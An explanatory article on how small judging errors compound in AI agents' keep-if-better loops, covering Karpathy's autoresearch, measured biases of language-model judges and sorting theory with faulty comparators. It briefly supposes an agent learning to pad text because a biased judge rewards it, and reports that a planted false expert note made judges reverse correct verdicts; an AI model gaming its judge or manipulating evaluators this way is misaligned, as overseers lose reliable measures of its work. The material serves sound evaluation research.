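# How small judging errors add up when an AI agent improves its work by repeated selection

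## The keep-if-better loop and its judge

An AI agent can improve a program, a prompt or a piece of writing by repeated selection. It proposes a small change, a test or reviewer compares the new version with the old one, and the agent keeps whichever is judged better and repeats the cycle. Computer scientists call this hill climbing, and the method is much older than language models. With language models, the agent can write almost any change and keep proposing more for as long as someone pays for the computing. The judging is the weak point, because no test measures quality perfectly and a run of several hundred cycles relies on the same imperfect test several hundred times.

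A well-known recent example is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (March 2026), in which an AI agent tries to improve the script that trains a small language model. The agent may change anything in that script, from the model's architecture to the amount of text it processes per step, but it cannot change the file that contains the data preparation and scoring code. A human writes the agent's instructions in a third file, in a page of ordinary English. After each edit, the script trains a model for exactly five minutes and then measures its validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on (lower is better). If the loss fell, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it discards the edit and tries something else.

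Karpathy let a private version of this system run for two days. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports about 700 experiments and 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster as a result. His notes in *Leaderboard*, the record page of nanochat, the training project on which he based autoresearch, fit that figure. They show that the time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Every improvement behind the new record came from the agent's work on a 12-layer model, half as deep as the one that set the record. So the gain was real, and it carried over to a model that the loop had never scored. But the 11% is the combined effect of all 20 changes. Each may have helped a little, or a handful may have produced the whole gain while the rest did nothing.

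An earlier, shorter run included a worthless keep. Tan reports in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* that the plot Karpathy published with the code shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, noticed that the last of the 15 was labelled "random seed 42 -> 137". The random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it determines things such as a model's initial weights. Changing it lowered the loss by chance, without improving how the model was trained.

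In the GitHub discussion of a later overnight run, a participant quotes Karpathy as saying that seed 137 "also didn't help here" and that a 5% warm-up of the learning rate, another of the plot's kept improvements, "did NOT reproduce". The seed is a very clear example of a false keep. The warm-up is harder to judge, because the later run started from a different script and a setting can help one script without helping another.

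### The parts of the loop

In any loop of this kind, the *incumbent* is the current version and a *candidate* is a proposed replacement. The *judge*, or comparator, is whatever decides which of two versions is better. In autoresearch the judge is a validation loss. Elsewhere it may be a score on test questions, a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) or a language model that reads two texts and picks one. A *round* is one cycle of proposing, judging, and keeping or rejecting. Under the *keep-if-better rule*, the loop accepts the round's best-scoring candidate if that candidate scores above the incumbent by any margin.

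The *true value* of a version is the quality that the loop's owner wants to raise, and the judge only estimates it. That quality has to be defined before anyone can call the judge wrong. Seed 137 lowered the loss on the script where the agent tried it, which might count as a success for an owner who wanted one small trained model with the lowest possible loss. But Karpathy wanted a better recipe, which a lucky seed does not provide, and the rules of the nanochat leaderboard require a change to carry over to models of other depths.

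The number of rounds a loop completes depends mostly on how long each judgment takes. Five-minute training runs allow about 12 rounds an hour, or roughly 100 in a night, by Karpathy's reckoning. The two-day run was a little faster, with one experiment about every four minutes. More hardware allows many more rounds. The AI company Prime Intellect set two agents to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible, and they made about 10,000 training runs, lowering the record from 2,990 steps, set by humans, to 2,930. When judging doesn't require training a model, even a modest setup reaches thousands of rounds. If an agent takes five seconds to redraft a paragraph and a language model takes another five to compare the two drafts, the loop completes 360 rounds an hour and nearly 3,000 in an eight-hour night.

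Most of those rounds end in rejection. The two-day run kept about 3% of what it tried, the 83-experiment run kept 18%, and a run on larger hardware that Tan mentions kept 29 changes out of 276, or about 10%. Most of the candidates the judge sees therefore deserve to fail, so even a small error rate can let through many useless changes. For example, a hypothetical judge that wrongly passed one useless candidate in a hundred would let through about seven in a run of 700 rounds, which is a lot compared with 20 keeps.

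Testing each candidate on more examples makes the judge more accurate, but leaves fewer rounds when the number of evaluations is fixed. Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, compared several such loops on tasks from abstract puzzles to database queries, allowing each 1,500 evaluations. Systems that check each promising candidate on 100 to 200 examples can test only about 7 to 13 candidates within that limit. Borthwick and colleagues' own system tests three agents on 20 examples in each round and completes about 21 rounds, but its judge is very rough. When the agents' accuracies differ by 1%, the better agent wins only about 45% of the rounds, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers deliberately accept this, arguing that selection only has to make the better version more likely to win, as it does in biological evolution.

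### Three kinds of error

*Random error* varies each time the judge answers the same question, so averaging reduces it. In his notes, Karpathy describes running one nanochat training command seven times, changing nothing, and recording each model's score on a collection of 22 tests. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Four were above the target, GPT-2's score of 0.2565, and three were below it, so judging the script on a single run would have passed or failed it more or less by chance. The average of the seven is above the target, but a rough calculation from the published scores puts the margin at only about a third of the average's standard error (the typical error of an average), so even seven runs hardly settle whether the script beats GPT-2. Karpathy adds that validation loss, the score autoresearch uses, is much less noisy.

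*Persistent error* stays the same when a measurement is repeated. Those seven runs had some of it too. They all read the training data in the same default order, and when Karpathy tried other orders, he found that the default was an unlucky one. Seventy more runs in the default order would have had the same error, and their average would have looked more trustworthy while staying just as far off.

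A developer writing for O'Reilly, the technical publisher, describes a worse case. The developer left a copy of autoresearch running overnight on a rented machine, where it did 40 experiments and kept nine. At some point a linter, a program that tidies code automatically, began resetting one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the script. From then on, the judge was scoring scripts that differed from what the agent had written. The runs finished normally and the numbers looked plausible. Repeating any experiment would have confirmed its result, because the linter would have made the same change again. The developer lost about four hours of computing before reading the logs.

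*Systematic bias* favours some feature in candidate after candidate. With judges of written text, the feature most often suspected is length. In autoresearch, it may be early speed. A commenter in another Hacker News thread asked what would happen if the agent chose a setting that learns faster in the first five minutes and then gets stuck. A five-minute judge would favour that setting and others like it. The 20 changes in the nanochat record also helped in training runs of nearly two hours, which is fair evidence that this bias did not ruin them. The size of the test model can also cause bias. Karpathy noted that the batch size (the amount of text per training step) that suited a 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one, which did better with twice as much. A judge that tests only small models will therefore err in the same direction on that setting every time.

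One way to write all this down is to split the score of a version *x* into four parts:

score(*x*) = *V*(*x*) + *b* · *f*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) + *e*

*V* is the true value. *b* · *f*(*x*) is systematic bias, where *f* measures some feature, such as length in words, and *b* is the credit the judge gives for each unit of it. *p*(*x*) is persistent error specific to that version, and it can be positive for one version and negative for the next. *e* is random error, which changes each time the judge is asked. If the judge is asked *n* times and the random errors are independent, averaging the answers shrinks the typical random error by a factor of √*n* but leaves the other terms unchanged.

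Whether an error counts as *p* or *e* depends on what changes between judgements. In another of its experiments with research agents, Prime Intellect found that the loss varies much less when a recipe is rerun on the same random seed than on a new one. It still varies a little, because graphics processors do not compute in a perfectly repeatable way. The luck of the seed is therefore a persistent error when every run uses the same seed, but a random error, which averaging can reduce, when each run draws a new one. In 42 of roughly 100 runs, agents discovered unprompted that reusing a seed reduces the noise, and several of the models reorganised their testing around this. The same distinction applies to test questions. Borthwick and colleagues draw 20 fresh examples for every round, so a lucky draw helps an agent once rather than in every round, as it would if the 20 never changed.

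### Telling the errors apart

The easiest check is to ask the judge the same question again under the same conditions. Any difference between its answers is random error, and a dozen repeats will show roughly how large that error is. Agreement between the answers proves much less, because a judge can repeat a wrong answer indefinitely, as in the linter case.

For a judge that compares two texts side by side, the next check is to swap the order. Suppose a language model picks the text in first position, and picks whatever is in first position again after the swap. Its answer then depended on the position, and no number of repeats in the original order would have exposed that. The check matters more in a loop than in a one-off comparison. If the software always shows the incumbent first, a lean towards the first position becomes a lean towards leaving things as they are, and a lean towards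 the second becomes a steady push to accept whatever the agent proposes. (Researchers have measured this and other biases in current language-model judges.)

Detecting other systematic biases takes a small experiment that varies one feature while holding quality fixed. For example, one can add sentences that contribute nothing to each of a hundred texts and see whether the scores go up. If they do, *b* is positive for length. Running an unchanged training script with several seeds works the same way. The seed has no bearing on the quality of the recipe, so any variation in the loss shows how much luck affects a single score.

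Persistent error in a single version is the hardest to catch, because repeating the measurement repeats the error and there is no feature shared with other versions that could be varied to expose it. Finding it takes a different measurement, such as fresh test questions or a longer training run. In the linter's case, comparing the file that ran with the file the agent saved would have been enough.

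### Two judges that are right 95% of the time

People usually summarise a judge by how often it agrees with experts, but that number does not distinguish between these errors. Suppose two judges of written text each agree with a panel of experts on 95% of pairs (the figures are invented). Judge A errs at random, with a 5% chance of picking the worse text in any pair. Judge B errs only when one text is longer because of padding. It always picks the padded text in those pairs, which make up 5% of the experts' collection.

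If each judge answers every question three times and we take the majority answer, A's error rate drops from 5% to about 0.7%, provided its mistakes are independent. B's error rate stays at 5%.

Suppose we run a loop of 1,000 rounds with each judge, asking it once per round, and 50 of the candidates do nothing but add 20 words of padding each. Both judges will make about 50 mistakes. A's mistakes are spread across all kinds of candidates, so it accepts only two or three of the padded ones. B accepts all 50, which leaves the text 1,000 words longer and worse. B could do even worse than this, because an agent that can see which of its changes survive may well start padding more often. If half of the candidates were padding, B would be wrong in half of the rounds, while A would still be wrong in one round out of 20.

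Judge A does damage too. It sometimes rejects a real improvement, which wastes time and may lose a good idea. It also sometimes replaces the incumbent with a worse version, and every later round builds on that version. A long enough run may or may not correct these mistakes as fast as they occur.

The question for any such loop is which of its judge's errors cancel over a long run, which stay bounded, and which grow with the number of rounds. Even random errors may not cancel, because a keep-if-better rule rejects candidates with bad luck and keeps some of those with good luck, rather than averaging the two. Seed 137, for example, was pure chance, and the loop kept it.

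## How biased today's language-model judges are

A loop that improves prose or research plans has no measure like validation loss, and its judge is usually another language model. Researchers measure such a judge's errors by comparing its choices with human preferences or by building pairs of answers whose relative quality they already know.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest recent comparisons of language-model judges with people. Human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, one annotator picked the better answer or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve language models then judged the same pairs, with the answers shown in both orders. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 69% of the time. Always giving the most common human verdict would have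 scored 66%. The gap is small because people called many ties and the models called far fewer. The best-known judges in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and several others are small, so the study's averages probably understate how good the best judges of late 2026 are.

### Answer order

The PRIMEAPE judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. On average, they picked whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Those verdicts can't be used to tell which answer is better. The small model Qwen2.5-7B chose the first position both times in 46% of comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 2%.

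Older open-weight models (those anyone can download) can be worse still. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four model families from 2024 and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when they swapped the order of the two answers. A judge choosing at random would reverse about half its verdicts, so a higher rate means that position decided many of them.

Newer judges are less affected by the order in which they see the answers, but they are still affected. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict in 78.5% of contests and Claude Opus 5.5 in 89.4%, with the other three models in between. Some of the reversals are random error, but hardly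 any of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's can be. It judged about 500 of the contests three times in both orders, and the combined result from the two orders never changed. Yet over the full set, swapping the order changed its verdict in 14% of contests.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 in five judges, and calls it negligible. But the test used pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. Position could probably affect the verdict more when the answers are different but similar in quality.

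### Length and formatting

The PRIMEAPE judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2%, so people share most of the models' preference for length. The difference of just under five percentage points is concentrated in pairs with very different lengths. When judging overall quality, the models chose the longer answer no more often than people did if the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 points more often if one answer was at least twice as long as the other. These figures cannot isolate the effect of length, because longer answers also differ in content. A loop that makes small edits will seldom show its judge two answers of such different lengths, so the bias in any one round may be too small to notice.

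To separate length from content, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, assembled answers from true and false statements and added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to some of them, regardless of quality. They defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Fifteen judges compared the answers in pools of 30. The bias was strong in cheap models. Between two equally good answers, Llama-3.1-8B would pick the elaborate one about 86% of the time (own calculation from the published coefficient). The same calculation gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly favoured the terse version. When Xu and colleagues ranked answers by these verdicts, Llama's top five contained only half of the five best answers, while nearly all of the stronger models found all five.

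This is good evidence about cheap judges but weaker evidence about frontier ones (the strongest models of the leading companies), since Xu and colleagues tested each of those on only one to three pools. The answers were also made of checkable facts, and a strong model that can check them has little need to rely on style. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to neutral in its single pool but clearly preferred longer answers in Soumik's test of 50 pairs. In each of those pairs, one answer was an expansion of the other, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The share of pairs in which Gemini picked the longer answer was 0.40 higher than the share in which it picked the shorter one. For Claude Sonnet 4 the difference was −0.12, a mild preference for shorter answers.

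Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content, but marked answers down for obvious filler. A check that pads texts with obvious filler could therefore miss a judge's severe bias towards padding that sounds substantial.

Formatting may bias judges more than length does. Soumik showed five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown, such as headings and bullet points. Four of them favoured the formatted version by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

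### Why more comparisons cannot separate quality from bias

It is natural to hope that a loop could learn its judge's bias from the verdicts it collects. Xu and colleagues prove that it can't, for any feature that belongs to the answers themselves. They use the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise comparison. Leaving position aside, the probability that the judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

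σ( (θᵢ + *c* · *x*ᵢ) − (θⱼ + *c* · *x*ⱼ) )

Here θ is an answer's true quality, *x* is the feature (1 for an elaborate answer, 0 for a terse one), and *c* is the credit the judge gives for that feature. The function σ turns a lead into a probability. A lead of 0 gives 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

In an invented example, a judge compares a terse answer, A, with an elaborate one, B, and prefers B 73% of the time. This gives B an apparent lead of about 1 on the log-odds scale. At least three explanations fit this result.

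| Explanation | Quality of A | Quality of B | Credit *c* | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better and the judge is fair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The two are equally good and the judge likes elaboration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B is worse and the judge likes elaboration a lot | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Ten thousand more comparisons of A with B would pin down the 73% very precisely, and all three rows would still predict it.

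Adding answers doesn't help either. Suppose C is also elaborate. Comparing B with C does show which of them is better, because both get the same credit and it cancels. But now raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount δ and lower *c* by δ. The elaborate answers keep their order among themselves, and so do the terse ones. When an elaborate answer meets a terse one, it gains δ in quality and loses δ in credit. In symbols,

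(θ + δ*x*) + (*c* − δ)*x* = θ + *c**x*

so every prediction stays exactly as it was. All that the comparisons can ever reveal is the apparent quality, θ + *c**x*. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 pools of real verdicts. They changed *c*, refitted the qualities, and found that the model fitted exactly as well as before, to four decimal places. Pools with 26 times as many comparisons were no more informative.

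Any method that claims to remove length bias using comparisons alone relies on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. Xu and colleagues made quality unrelated to length in their pools, which is why their estimates for the fifteen judges are meaningful. The assumption is often false elsewhere. In a collection of machine-written summaries, people tended to score the longer ones higher, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

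Breaking the tie takes information from outside the comparisons. One way to get it is to write the same content at two lengths and treat the versions as equal in quality. When the judge compares them, quality cancels and only *c* remains, though someone still has to check that the extra words add no value. A few trusted labels, from people or a much better judge, also help. Xu and colleagues propose switching the correction on only if the corrected model agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more labels, this rule never switched on a harmful correction in their trials, but even with 40 labels it switched on a helpful one only 59% of the time. Position bias is easier to measure because the same two answers can be shown in either order, which changes position while keeping quality fixed.

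### Preference for related models

Quality and bias are just as easy to confuse when a model judges its own answers or those of a related model. In nine of the twelve such pairings in PRIMEAPE, the judge favored these answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points more than people and unrelated judges did.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own model family by comparing the support the same answers got from that family's judge and from the other three families' judges. All four families showed a preference, between 3.4 and 8.4 points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for everyone else's is misleading because it mixes bias with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi, a weaker family, not at all, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four families', so any judge should have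 favoured them. Familiarity seems to explain much of the preference, since judges find text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this cut the estimated effect by 61%.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no such preference when there was no writing style to recognise. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's selections. Seven scored their own higher on average, but the effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. However, labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another model's raised its score by about 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it.

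When one model writes every version, a judge's preference for that model's style helps the current version and the proposed replacement about equally. The preference matters more when a human wrote the starting version or when several models compete. In either case, labels and comments can mislead the judge. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that one false note attributed to an expert reviewer led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, even though they had tools to check the work.

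### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among several models reduces errors much less than it would if the models erred independently. Five independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would reach the right majority answer 84% of the time (own calculation). Mikhailov and colleagues scored real judges from 0 to 100 on a measure that gives "A", "B" and "tie" equal weight. The best single judge scored 49.4, and a majority of the top five scored 48.9. Larger panels, which included weaker judges, did worse.

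The judges often make the same mistakes. When one of the top five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, against an overall error rate of 38%. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that the human annotator had rejected. Mixing model families barely helps, because judges from different families agreed with one another almost as much as judges from the same family.

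Han and Kim found similar results with newer models. They ranked the nine systems in their contests by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the one from human votes. The two best judges each had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking (1 would be a perfect match), while the majority verdict of all five judges had 0.78. Three cheaper judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the contests where each picked a winner. If their errors were independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Some of the excess comes from the human votes, because each contest has only one user's vote. When that user prefers an answer most people would reject, all good judges disagree with the vote.

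Han and Kim also cite Guneet Kohli's 2026 paper *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows how correlated errors can reduce a panel's effective size. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of *n* judges is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent judges, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.3 (own calculation, as an illustration).

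A second judge is still useful for catching a bad one. In 23 pairings of systems where human votes had a clear winner, GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, reached a firm conclusion on 14 and was right on only seven of them. Counting only the conclusions that another company's judge shared removed six of the seven wrong ones and kept all seven right ones, but left 15 pairings undecided. Combining the two best judges didn't help, because each was right on 22 of the 23 pairings and both were wrong on the same one.

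### When the question itself is hard

Most of these tests use everyday questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks models to make a harder judgment, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

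That left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the chosen labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. The other frontier models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%, but with so few pairs each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so that model may be no worse than guessing.

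A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used little computing and no web search. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but higher effort didn't reliably help the other models.

Some of the models' errors came from a bias toward proposals that answered the question that had prompted them well, although the researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to dwell on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on well under half of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but they most resemble a loop, where every candidate answers the same brief as the incumbent.

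## Sorting and choosing with a faulty comparator

The simplest way to find the best version in a list is to compare each version with the best so far and keep the winner. With a perfect judge, this takes *n* − 1 comparisons for *n* versions, and no method can do it in fewer. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) traces the study of imperfect comparisons to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's work in 1961. Computer scientists have since worked out how much damage such comparisons can do and what it takes to prevent it.

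### Errors that change from one answer to the next

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, assumed that each comparison is correct with at least some fixed probability above one half, and that errors are independent, even between repeats of the same comparison. Repeating a comparison can therefore make its result as reliable as the user likes, and the only question is how many repetitions that takes.

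The obvious method is to repeat every comparison until all the majority verdicts are almost certainly right. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time and a run has 1,000 comparisons. To keep the chance of any wrong verdict below 1%, each verdict can be wrong at most once in 100,000 times. That requires taking the majority of 11 answers for each comparison, or 11,000 answers in all (own calculation). A run ten times as long would need only 15 answers per comparison, because the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the run's length.

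Feige and colleagues proved that sorting a whole list requires this logarithmic growth, but finding the best item doesn't. One of their methods is a knockout tournament that compares each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on. The version that wins most of a pair's comparisons advances. Half of all the pairings occur in the first round, so the extra comparisons in later rounds add little to the total. With 1,024 versions and the same 95% judge, this method takes 3,049 comparisons, and the best version wins the tournament about 94% of the time. A knockout with one comparison per pairing takes 1,023, but the best version wins only 60% of the time, because it has a 5% risk of losing in each of ten rounds (own calculation).

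Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, found the exact cost of the best possible method. If the judge errs with probability *p* and the user accepts a probability *Q* of ending up with the wrong version, the average number of comparisons is close to

*n* · ln(1/*Q*) / [(1 − 2*p*) · ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)]

when *Q* is small. For 1,000 versions and a 1% risk, this gives about 1,700 comparisons with a judge that is right 95% of the time, 14,000 with one that is right 70% of the time and 57,000 at 60% (own calculation). Claude Fable 5's accuracy in *TASTE* was also 60%, but 57,000 comparisons would help only if each new answer had an independent chance of being right. Putting all 1,000 versions in the correct order is harder. For Feige and colleagues' sorting method, an upper limit quoted in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) comes to about 42,000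 comparisons with the 95% judge (own calculation), and that paper's own method needs fewer.

All these figures assume that the judge errs no more often on close pairs than on easy ones. Real judges err more often on close pairs, and if two versions are equally good, repeating the comparison won't show which is better. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) therefore let the error rate approach one half as two items get closer in quality. They require only a winner that is nearly as good as the best item, meaning that it would win at least a share ½ − ε of its comparisons with that item.

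Their method is again a knockout, and it limits how much quality each round may lose. The first round may lose about 21% of the total allowance ε, the second 16%, the third 13%, and so on. These losses add up, but they shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds ε. Each round needs at least 1.6 times as many repeats per pair as the one before, which is manageable because it has only half as many pairs. A loop, by contrast, compares one pair in every round, so judging the later rounds more carefully would increase the work in each of them.

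### Errors that repetition cannot remove

*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2018) studies a judge that errs with a fixed probability, independently for each pair of items it compares. Repeating a comparison is either impossible, as in a soccer league where each pair of teams plays only one match, or gives the same answer.

No method can recover the exact order from such verdicts. Two versions that are neighbours in the true order are equally likely to beat any third version, so only their direct comparison gives evidence of which is better, and that comparison may be wrong. Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. If every verdict has the same error rate, this is the maximum-likelihood order, the one that makes the observed verdicts most probable.

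The order that best fits the verdicts is provably very likely to be close to the true one. A wrong order that disagrees with the true order on *d* pairs can fit the verdicts as well as the true order only if at least half of the verdicts on those pairs were wrong, and the probability of that falls exponentially as *d* grows. There are many wrong orders, but not enough to offset this fall. With high probability, the displacements of all *n* items (how many places each one is off) add up to at most a constant times *n*, and the largest is at most a constant times log *n*.

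No algorithm can do fundamentally better, as Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors*. Take two items that are *k* places apart in the true order, and imagine a second world in which they have traded places but the judge gave exactly the same verdicts. An algorithm sees the same thing in both worlds, so it must misorder the pair in one of them. The worlds differ only in which verdicts count as errors, and only 2*k* − 1 verdicts are affected: the one between the two items, and the ones between each of them and the *k* − 1 items in the middle. The second world can therefore be less likely than the first by a factor of at most (*p*/(1 − *p*)) raised to the power 2*k* − 1. It follows that any algorithm misorders the pair with a probability of at least

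½ · (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − 1)

This probability is 2.6% for neighbours and less than 0.01% for items two places apart if the judge errs 5% of the time. If the judge errs 30% of the time, the probability is 21% for neighbours, 4% at two places and 0.7% at three (own calculation). The distance at which it falls to one in *n* is proportional to log *n*, so no algorithm can guarantee to keep every item closer than this to its correct place with a risk of failure below one in *n*.

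In practice, the displacements are small if the judge is good. Geissmann and colleagues simulated their own sorting method on lists of up to 16,384 items. With a 5% error rate, the average item ended up about half a place from its true position, whatever the length of the list, and the worst-placed item in the longest lists was nine places off. With a 25% error rate, the average was about five places and the worst was 71. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that achieves the best possible displacements for *n* items in time proportional to *n* log *n*, the same growth rate as sorting with a perfect judge.

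These encouraging results rely on two conditions that a loop usually fails to meet. The first is that each item is compared with many others, so that the right verdicts about it outweigh the few wrong ones. A keep-if-better loop compares each candidate only with the incumbent, so it has no other evidence to correct a wrong verdict. Even when every pair is compared, the item with the most wins is seldom the best, though it is usually one of the better ones. In *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2018), Braverman and Mossel put the chance that it is the best at roughly 1/√*n* for *n* items, or about 3% for 1,000 items.

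The second condition is that errors are independent from pair to pair. The persistent error described earlier, *p*(*x*), breaks this condition because it belongs to a version and follows it into every pair. If a judge overrates a program because its comments contain a false note from an expert reviewer, the judge will overrate that program against every opponent. Adding more opponents won't correct the mistake, just as repeating the judgment wouldn't.

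### Errors confined to close calls

A third model makes no assumption about probability. In *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (2018), Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues assume that the judge is always right when two values differ by more than some threshold δ. Otherwise, the judge may give either answer for any reason, including bias, chance or malice. The idea comes from psychology, where the *just noticeable difference* is the smallest difference in a quantity such as weight or brightness that a person can reliably detect.

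This suits a loop well because a candidate is usually a small edit of the incumbent. Most comparisons are therefore close, unlike in a sports league, where most matches are between teams of clearly different strength.

No method can guarantee finding the best version with such a judge, so we compare methods by how far below the best their choice might be. The safest is a round-robin, which compares every pair and picks the version with the most wins. Its choice is never more than 2δ below the best. To see why, let *x* be the best version and suppose *y* is more than 2δ worse. Any version that *y* beats is at most δ better than *y*, so it is more than δ worse than *x*, and *x* must beat it too. Since *x* also beats *y*, it has more wins than *y*, so *y* can't come first.

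Three versions are enough to show that no method can guarantee a choice less than 2δ worse than the best. Let A, B and C have true values of 0, δ and 2δ. A against B and B against C are both close calls, and the judge gets both wrong, picking A over B and B over C. C is 2δ better than A, so the judge correctly picks C over A. Each version then has one win and one loss, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer any of them. Any fixed rule for choosing among them will pick A, the worst, under some labelling of the three. Choosing at random picks A a third of the time.

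Language models do produce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the problem as significant even in GPT-4, and reports that an earlier attempt to reduce it with six different prompts helped only a little. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer judges may be more consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that when preferences are circular, results against a single opponent are a poor measure of quality. It therefore holds tournaments among the language models it ranks instead of comparing them all with one baseline. A selection loop is exposed to this problem because it compares each candidate with a single opponent by design.

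A round-robin needs many comparisons, almost 524,000 for 1,024 versions. Methods that use fewer can choose a worse version, and how much worse depends on the chain of verdicts that connects the chosen version to the best one. If the chosen version beat *a*, and *a* beat the best version, the chain has two links. At each link, the winner can be worse than the version it beat by up to δ, so the chosen version can be up to 2δ worse than the best. With ten links, it can be up to 10δ worse.

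| Method, with 1,024 versions | Comparisons | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 523,776 | 2δ |
| Ajtai and colleagues' method | at most 65,536 | 2δ |
| Random pivots | under 2,048 on average | 2δ |
| Single-elimination knockout | 1,023 | 10δ |
| Each winner meets the next newcomer | 1,023 | 1,023δ |

The third method comes from *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018). It picks a version at random as the pivot, compares it with all the others, discards those that lose and repeats the process with those that win. The best version can lose only to a pivot within δ of it, and every version that beats that pivot is within δ of it, so the loss is at most 2δ. The method needs an average of two comparisons per version if the judge's answers are fixed in advance. A judge that adapts its answers during the search could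 force far more comparisons, but not a bigger loss.

In each round of a knockout, the best remaining version can lose to one that is δ worse. Ajtai and colleagues note that these losses can add up to at least δ · log₂ *n* for *n* versions. With 1,024 versions, there are ten rounds, so the loss can reach at least 10δ. A keep-if-better loop uses the last method in the table. In the worst case, the versions arrive from best to worst, each δ below the one before. Every comparison is then close enough for the judge to get wrong, and it picks the newer version each time, so the search ends with the worst one.

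Ordinary sorting methods can fail just as badly. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. Ajtai and colleagues consider a list in reverse order, with neighbours δ apart. The judge may approve every pair as it stands, so nothing moves, and the item in first place stays (*n* − 1)δ below the best.

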